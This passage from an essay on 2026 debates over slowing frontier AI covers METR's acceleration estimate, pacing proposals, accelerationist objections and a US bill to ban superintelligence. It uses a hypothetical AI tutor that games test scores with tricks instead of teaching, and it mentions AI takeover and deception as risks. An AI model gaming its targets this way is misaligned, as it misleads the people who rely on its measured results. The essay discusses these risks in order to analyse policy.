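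Sceptics doubted that the AI companies calling for a slower pace would follow through. In the LessWrong post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) points out that heads of the same companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and then sped up. Within weeks of the new calls, the companies released models that beat their earlier ones. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is right about the dangers of commercial competition but can't be relied on to restrain his own industry. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Amodei had compared outside monitors at Anthropic to bank regulators, and Karpf replies that banks obey regulators because the government can punish them. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allows that the companies may be sincere but observes that a slower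 pace would also benefit the leading companies commercially.

Such a motive doesn't show that the proposal is bad, just as Verdon's chip company doesn't show that e/acc is wrong. But the motive is a good reason to want rules that someone else enforces.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", Associated Press, 2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more for worse products. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

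One company may slow down by itself without breaking this law, but it has the most to lose if the others don't follow. If companies can't legally agree on a common limit, any such limit would have to come from governments.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has since checked whether AI is speeding up its own development. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined private data on models, computing power and staffing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly finds that Anthropic was probably improving its models, at least on well-defined tasks, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

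The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

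Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed the removals and took no payment. But the published figures alone are compatible with either a small acceleration or a very large one.

If the true figure is about two, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by how efficiently the researchers' methods use that power. If growth in computing power and better methods each used to contribute half a unit of progress a year, and computing power keeps growing as before, better methods would have to contribute one and a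 half units a year to bring the total to two. That is three times as much as they used to contribute, and Cotra estimates two to three times.

Better methods in turn come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally, then

speed of discovery = √(work × computing power for experiments)

If work counts for half of the result and computing power stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up, so Cotra guesses that the true figure is now about ten times. Anthropic's staff put it at about 12. Both figures are rough. If work counted for 70 per cent of the result, for example, a threefold speed-up would take less than five times as much work.

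Cotra adds that if this acceleration feeds on itself and the trend continues, it would produce superintelligence within a year. Neither condition is certain, because shortages of chips or ideas could slow the process at any point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion and points out that the companies could still choose to stop, or others could stop them.

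AI can speed up research without posing an immediate danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An accelerationist could reasonably welcome both conclusions, because an AI that doubles the speed of AI research might do the same for medicine. But new drugs also need trials on patients, and designing a drug with AI doesn't make patients respond to it any faster.

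### What slowing down would involve

A pause stops development for a time. Leicht (2026) explains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing instead means choosing its speed, so that people could speed up when they felt secure and slow down when institutions couldn't cope. He thinks a pause would be a blunder if development then resumed in worse conditions. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, which lets supporters promise too much and opponents attack things nobody has proposed.

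*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes requiring AI companies to move some of their computing power from making models more capable to other uses. The companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check. In the paper's illustration, a company cuts the share for making models more capable from 64 per cent to 19 and raises the share for serving customers from 19 per cent to 51. Customers would get more of the AI that already exists and safety research would get more computing power, so the plan would slow only the development of more capable models. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the share for that development at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree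 on something more lasting.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next one, and would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for all leading companies. If a company produced a new model every 90 days and could not work on the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait would make each round about 16 per cent longer, and a 90-day wait would double it. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could continue with the previous model. Anthropic's own wait is therefore modest, though it answers the charge that the company has only talked.

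### The case against a pause, and an accelerationist case for pacing

Accelerationists have argued against such limits since the first calls for a pause. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen compared AI regulation to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers because they could make money from illegal sales. Andreessen thought people sincerely worried about AI were likewise helping large companies that wanted protection from startups and open-source competitors. Thompson's and Karpf's remarks about the companies' interests give this argument some support. But knowing who benefits from a rule does little to show whether the danger is real. The Baptists were right that alcohol harmed people, even though Prohibition failed.

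Andreessen also feared that China would win the race if America held back. Limiting Anthropic's research would indeed do little good if a less careful developer took the lead. How long America could wait depends on how far ahead it is, and the best open-weight Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones. America could therefore stay ahead through Amodei's 14-day delay and perhaps a 90-day one, but hardly through a decade's delay without China's agreement.

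Accelerationists object most passionately to the power that enforcing restrictions would require. Buterin, who is more sympathetic to a pause than they are, argued in 2024 that a system just short of dangerous would be worth trillions of dollars, so only a very strong international authority could stop people from building one. Once that authority existed, others would try to use it against technologies they disliked, such as genetic engineering. This risk is greatest for a ban with no end date that covers every computer. It is much smaller for Larsen and Dean's audits, which concern a handful of companies, though a government that gets used to auditing them may later want to audit many more.

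Some accelerationist arguments support slower development. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The history of gene therapy shows how going slower can speed up progress overall. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old American, died in a trial after researchers had overlooked warning signs. Regulators halted other trials, investors left, and the United States didn't approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Patients might have had treatments years earlier if the researchers had been slower and more careful.

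An accelerationist who cares only about speed can still calculate when a delay is worthwhile. If an AI disaster would set the field back by ten years, a one-year delay saves time on average if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than ten percentage points. A six-week delay would need to lower it by just over one point.

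## Which aims to choose, and who may choose them

An accelerationist who cares only about speed can work out when a delay saves time. Most people care about other things too, and they can't judge a delay, or a new technology, until they know what they want from it. Many critics of e/acc therefore want people to choose the aims of progress openly. Their argument has three premises:

1. Technology, speed and efficiency are means, and means are worth having only for the ends they serve.
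2. A society that leaves technology to markets has already selected an end, which is whatever customers will pay for.
3. Some results of technology are permanent, so people can't always wait and correct their mistakes later.

The critics conclude that people should choose the aims of progress deliberately, and do so before the most powerful technologies arrive.

Suppose a town with 1,000 pupils replaces its 60 teachers with an AI system. Test scores rise enough to move the average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile nationally, and the town saves $3 million a year. Whether this is progress depends on the school's purpose.

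### Testing the premises

Hardly any parent would want higher test scores without more knowledge or better prospects, so scores are a means. But people don't always know their ends in advance. In Collier and Crawford's exchange, Crawford praises progress for creating "amazing new things that people didn't even know they needed". Hardly anyone in 1850 was hoping for recorded music, but many people would now hate to live without it. The philosopher John Dewey argued that people revise their ends as they learn what different means require them to give up and what they make possible. This objection doesn't refute the premise, but it does mean that people have to be willing to change the aims they choose for progress.

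The history of eflornithine, a drug that cures a deadly form of sleeping sickness, supports the premise that wants count in a market according to the money behind them. Its maker stopped producing it in the 1990s because the African patients who needed it couldn't pay. In 2000 other companies began selling it in America as a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair. Nobody had to decide that this use mattered more than the patients' lives. Production for the patients resumed in 2001, after doctors had campaigned for it.

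The economist Friedrich Hayek would have objected that a market has no end of its own and lets people pursue theirs. That is true, but lawmakers influence which inventions are profitable through patent and liability laws. A society that leaves technology to markets therefore accepts one way of weighing people's ends, in which the poor count for little and people not yet born for almost nothing. Even Andreessen, in the manifesto he published through his firm, a16z, defends growth by naming ends such as knowledge and well-being. None of this proves that weighing ends differently would give better results.

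Some harm is permanent. Sailors and hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow within about 30 years of its discovery in 1741. But delay can also cause permanent harm, as when a child dies before a vaccine arrives. The permanence of some harm is therefore a reason to take extra care with all decisions whose effects can't be reversed, including decisions to ban something.

Together the premises make a good case for thinking about aims early. They don't show that a society needs a single aim or that a single authority should choose it, and opponents' best arguments are against those further claims.

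### Five candidate aims

The town could judge its new school by any of these aims:

| Aim | What it counts | What it leaves out | When the town may replace its teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Everyone's well-being, added together | Who gains and who loses | If the total rises |
| Capabilities | What each person is really able to do and be | Further gains for people who already have enough | If everyone still has enough of each important capability |
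| Techno-humanism | Human well-being and people's power to shape their lives | How to rank one kind of well-being against another | Probably if families freely choose it |
| Human dignity | Whether each person gets the respect owed to everyone | How much better one acceptable choice is than another | If pupils and teachers get fair treatment |
| Open options | What people will still be able to choose later | How good life is in the meantime | If the town can change its mind |

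**Total welfare.** Suppose that, on some scale of well-being, each pupil gains 3 points and each teacher loses 40. The gains come to 3,000 and the losses to 2,400, so anyone who wants the highest total should approve. If the pupils also miss their teachers and lose 1 point each, the change lowers the total by 400 and they should object. Nobody can measure well-being this precisely. The town could also use its savings to pay each former teacher $50,000 a year, which might leave everyone better off. But if it kept the money and the total still rose, the teachers' losses would be no reason to stop by this standard.

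**Capabilities.** People get used to deprivation, so their satisfaction can be misleading. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Families generally treated widows worse than widowers, yet fewer than 3 per cent of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half the widowers. In the same way, pupils who had never had a human teacher might not miss one.

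Since 1979 Sen has argued that governments should look instead at capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. A man who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but he has the option to eat. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten capabilities, including health, thought, emotional attachment and play, and argues that governments must bring everyone up to an adequate level in each. On her view, higher scores can't make up for a childhood with nobody at school to become attached to. Sen declined to fix a list because he wanted each society to settle it through public discussion. The town's residents would still have to decide how much of each capability is enough.

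**Techno-humanism.** Jason Crawford, a leading advocate of progress, argues in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being, and "not in themselves". He differs from Verdon, who measures progress by captured energy. In *Chapter 3, Ode to Man*, Crawford takes his aim from the psychologist Steven Pinker's definition of humanism as the goal of maximising human flourishing, which includes health, freedom, knowledge and love.

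However, Crawford told Collier that he recognises no "universal utility function", only each person's own values. It is unclear what "maximising" means without a common scale when one person gains and another loses. In the town, pupils might gain knowledge while they and their teachers lost something closer to love. Crawford's respect for individual choice suggests letting each family decide. That works in a city with many schools, but if most families in a small town chose the AI, the others might be too few to keep a school with human teachers open.

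**Human dignity.** Leo XIV and Kant defend equal dignity on different grounds, but either could ask the town to give the teachers a hearing, let pupils appeal against the system's decisions, and avoid experimenting on children without their parents' knowledge. Dignity works better as a limit than as a quantity to increase, because once the town has met such conditions, dignity gives it little reason to prefer slightly higher scores to slightly lower ones. It is also vague enough that supporters and opponents of assisted dying both appeal to it.

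**Open options.** In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then take a long time to reflect on what to do with its future. On the same principle, the town should keep some teachers and a way to train more, so that it can still hire them if it later votes to bring them back. But keeping options open can't be the whole aim, because most good things require commitment. A couple who put off deciding whether to have children, for example, will eventually lose the choice.

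People who disagree about aims can often agree about what to do. When UNESCO consulted thinkers from many traditions about human rights in 1947, the philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that they could agree on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. A trial with willing families would probably be acceptable under all five aims, provided that the town paid the displaced teachers and kept some adults who would notice an unhappy child. The aims would conflict over replacing every teacher permanently, but the town can start the trial before settling that.

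### What Hayek and e/acc have against central aims

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek argued that nobody can gather in one place all the knowledge an economy needs. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and millions of people use less of it without knowing why. A planner would have to find out about the mine, everyone's uses for tin and all the substitutes. Schools depend on scattered knowledge too. A teacher may know that a boy stopped doing his homework when his father left, but an official in the capital could not learn this from test results.

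Hayek also objected that people may agree to plan without agreeing on what the plan is for. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he compared them to travellers who set off together before choosing a destination. Most of them may end up somewhere they never wanted to go. Crawford calls the progress movement "Hayekian" because its members would rather let many people try things and see what works.

Both objections are strong against a government that wants to direct all technology towards one goal. They also apply to the town's new school if the company that supplies it judges every pupil by the same test. But prices leave out harm to people who take no part in a sale, and Hayek admitted in the same book that prices alone can't deal with factory smoke. He opposed central plans but accepted general rules, including laws against poisonous substances, limits on working hours and a guaranteed minimum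 of food, shelter and clothing.

Verdon and bayeslord make a similar case in engineering terms in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that the economy is chaotic, but regulators rely on simple models in which a rule has one or two predictable effects. Regulators also see only part of what is happening, because information gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy. Verdon and bayeslord think even a government that watched everybody would fail, since it would have to reduce what it saw to something officials could understand. They add that if the people at the top are corrupt, the whole system goes wrong.

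China's Great Leap Forward went wrong in most of these ways. In 1958 the government told people to kill sparrows because they ate grain, but sparrows also ate insects, and with fewer sparrows, insects damaged the crops. Local officials reported harvests much larger than the real ones, so the state took grain that villagers needed to live on. Hardly anyone dared to correct Mao Zedong, and tens of millions of people starved.

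But governments can rule out a particular harm without managing everything else. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Companies found the substitutes themselves, so governments didn't need a complete model of the atmosphere or the refrigerator trade. The ozone layer is now recovering. The founders' warning about hierarchies also applies to a large AI company, whose managers may be just as badly informed as a minister and harder to remove.

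People who choose aims for others can do great harm even if they mean well. From the 1880s, Canada's government sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to boarding schools that were supposed to improve their lives by making them more like other Canadians. Their parents had no say in the schools' aims. Staff punished the children for speaking their own languages, and thousands died.

### Searching without a goal

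*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested whether computer programs get stuck when they aim straight for a goal. People get stuck this way in a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when they pull, so they can escape only by pushing their fingers further in.

They simulated robots in a maze and bred new robots from the most successful ones over many generations. One method counted a robot as successful if it finished close to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished where few had finished before. It gave a robot that stopped at point x the score

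ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest points at which other robots had stopped, so the score is the average distance to them. Lehman and Stanley ran both methods on several tasks, including one in which two-legged robots had 15 seconds to walk as far as they could:

| Task | Aiming for the goal | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|
| Easier maze | Solved in all 40 runs, after about 56,000 attempts | Solved in all 40 runs, after about 18,000 attempts |
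| Harder maze | Solved in 3 of 40 runs | Solved in 39 of 40 runs |
| Harder maze with two outer walls removed | Solved in 2 of 100 runs | Solved in 5 of 100 runs |
| Walking | 2.9 metres on average | 4.0 metres on average |

The harder maze had dead ends that led close to the exit, and robots bred to approach the exit piled up in them. Choosing parents at random worked slightly better, with 4 successes in 40 runs. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extended the idea to schools and research funding. They argued that the steps towards a great discovery seldom look like progress towards it. If they are right, a town that wants to discover better ways of teaching should let its schools try very different methods, even if some score lower for a while.

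This is good evidence against rewarding only visible progress towards an ambitious goal, but accelerationists can't use it to defend markets in particular, because companies pursue profit, which can also lead into dead ends. Lehman and Stanley also caution against concluding that novelty search is "better". They still had to check each robot against the exit to know when one had solved the maze, and without the outer walls a robot could be novel simply by wandering off in a new direction. The program could also make up to 250,000 attempts because a robot that failed hurt nobody.

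### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The British government later tried to bring down inflation by setting targets for the money supply, but dropped them after the link between money supply and inflation proved unreliable. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put Goodhart's observation, now known as Goodhart's law, in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

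Suppose each pupil in the town has 100 hours of lessons. An hour of proper teaching adds one point to the pupil's score and one unit of knowledge, while an hour of practising test tricks adds two points and no knowledge. If human teachers spend 90 hours on proper teaching and 10 on tricks, each pupil gains 110 points and 90 units of knowledge. An AI system optimised for scores will spend all 100 hours on tricks, so each pupil gains 200 points and no knowledge.

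Scores can mislead even if nobody games them. If luck causes half of the variation in scores among 100 tutoring programs, the top-scoring program will on average be only half as far above the rest as it seems.

Pressure to raise test scores can encourage cheating. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found signs of serious cheating by staff in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's primary school classrooms each year, and more when the rewards for high scores increased. But targets can also work. From 2004, English hospitals had to treat, admit or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours, and Jonathan Gruber and colleagues estimated that this cut deaths among the patients affected by about 14 per cent.

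Goodhart's law is a strong objection to steering progress by any single number, including the ones accelerationists prefer. For example, a civilisation that made energy use its target could meet it by running heaters in the desert.

### Limits, several aims and reversible steps

One way round these problems is to set limits instead of targets. A fire code requires exits but doesn't tell an architect what to build. Similarly, the town could require that every pupil sees a responsible adult each day and leave the schools to experiment with the rest. This fits Hayek's preference for general rules. It also resembles an idea Lehman and Stanley take from nature, where a new kind of organism can live in almost any way as long as it reproduces. They suggest that such minimum conditions could keep a search for novelty from drifting aimlessly. People can cheat on limits too, as Volkswagen did with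 software that reduced its cars' emissions only during tests, so somebody has to inspect real behaviour.

The town could also pursue several aims at once. If scores rose while attendance fell, or while pupils did no better on a different test that carried no rewards, residents would have reason to suspect that the scores were being gamed. But more measures mean more disagreements about how to weigh them, and Lehman and Stanley note that adding objectives doesn't always make a search easier.

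Reversible steps let people learn before they commit themselves. The town could start with two classes and keep its teachers on the payroll. Such a trial is only partly reversible, since a child whose lessons go badly at eight can't be eight again. It may also go out of date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate the growth of effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient methods, as

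1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times a year

They round this down to ten. At that rate, effective computing power would grow a thousandfold during a three-year trial, and the town's careful results would describe an obsolete system. Genewein and colleagues also calculate that if the cost of running an AI task falls by three quarters each year, a task that costs $1 billion now will cost about $250,000 in six years. A system is much harder to withdraw once thousands of people, rather than a few companies, can afford to run it. Reversible steps therefore protect people only if those people can review the results quickly or slow the technology during the review.

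### A few people's morality

Someone still has to set these limits and trials, and at present AI designers make many of these choices themselves. Some companies, including Anthropic, write a "constitution", a statement of how their AI should behave. In paragraph 107 of his encyclical, Leo XIV accepts that AI could become more moral but says this "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) interprets this as a comment on such constitutions, which the Pope wants people to discuss and test against shared standards of social justice.

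His point holds even if the few choose well. Suppose the town's AI teaches children to be honest and kind, and a company abroad decided what those words mean. Parents might approve of every lesson and still object that they can't change any of them. An unbeliever can ignore a papal encyclical much more easily than a child can ignore her only teacher, which weakens the reply a critic could make that popes also decide moral questions for others.

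Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah partly agreed at the encyclical's presentation in May. According to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), he said that computer scientists can't settle AI's ethical limits alone, because ambition, competition and money influence them, and that companies need informed critics. A company can still ignore critics who expose its bad choices.

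The founders of e/acc would rather let people leave a community whose choices they dislike. A footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a chain of "network states" with different systems of government that compete for members and money, so that several good systems would emerge. Families who disliked the AI school could move to the next town. This competition rewards governments for listening, but poor families find it harder to move, and nobody can move away from an AI system that threatens the whole world.

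Public decisions give people a say without requiring them to leave. Between 2016 and 2018, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens heard from experts and campaigners on abortion and other questions. It recommended a more liberal abortion law, and 66 per cent of voters backed the change in a referendum. Ordinary people can evidently deal with a hard moral question if they have time. But about a year and a half passed between the assembly's first meetings and the referendum. If AI's effective computing power grew tenfold a year, it would rise about thirtyfold in that time. Majorities can also treat minorities badly, so limits based on dignity have to apply to voters too.

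### How the choice is being made in 2026

Most Americans would choose a slower pace. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, by the Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Sanders (2026), adds that about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted high priority for protecting workers. Only about half wanted it for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

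CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it, and are optimistic about what it can do for science. Neither result shows how long people would wait for, say, a cancer treatment. Americans also don't much trust politicians to choose for them. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one.

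President Trump has chosen a different aim. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. In August his administration completed a framework for testing the most advanced models. The president's order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the framework is voluntary, and the White House still hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so citizens couldn't judge its rules.

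American states have passed their own AI laws. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a national framework that would override these laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Companies would find a single set of rules easier to follow, but anyone who accepts e/acc's argument for variety has a reason to let 50 states try different rules. Athena Smith expects differences between states to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard has become possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Lawfare, 2026).

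The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Companies would need the department's approval before releasing advanced systems. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could shut down their companies. Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate in March, to stop data centre construction until Congress passed safeguards. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, he argues that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future.

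Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a limit instead of a target, but it is unclear where the limit falls. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers would call AGI. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive people, though an ordinary chatbot can already write a convincing lie. A simple tutoring program would remain legal in the town, but a general system that could replace its teachers, doctors and accountants might not.

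The bill would also move a great deal of power from companies to one department, the kind of authority that e/acc's founders distrust. But voters could at least replace the president who appoints the department's head, whereas they have no vote on who runs an AI company. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it faced long odds in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The midterms have since strengthened the Democrats, though Trump could still veto the bill.

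A ban in America alone would leave other countries free to build superintelligence. The bill would therefore commit the United States to seek international agreements against it and to use tools such as export controls. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Sanders urged Trump to work on limits with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who visited Washington that week, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. But Trump said in the same week that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, and a president who believes that has little reason to agree to limits.
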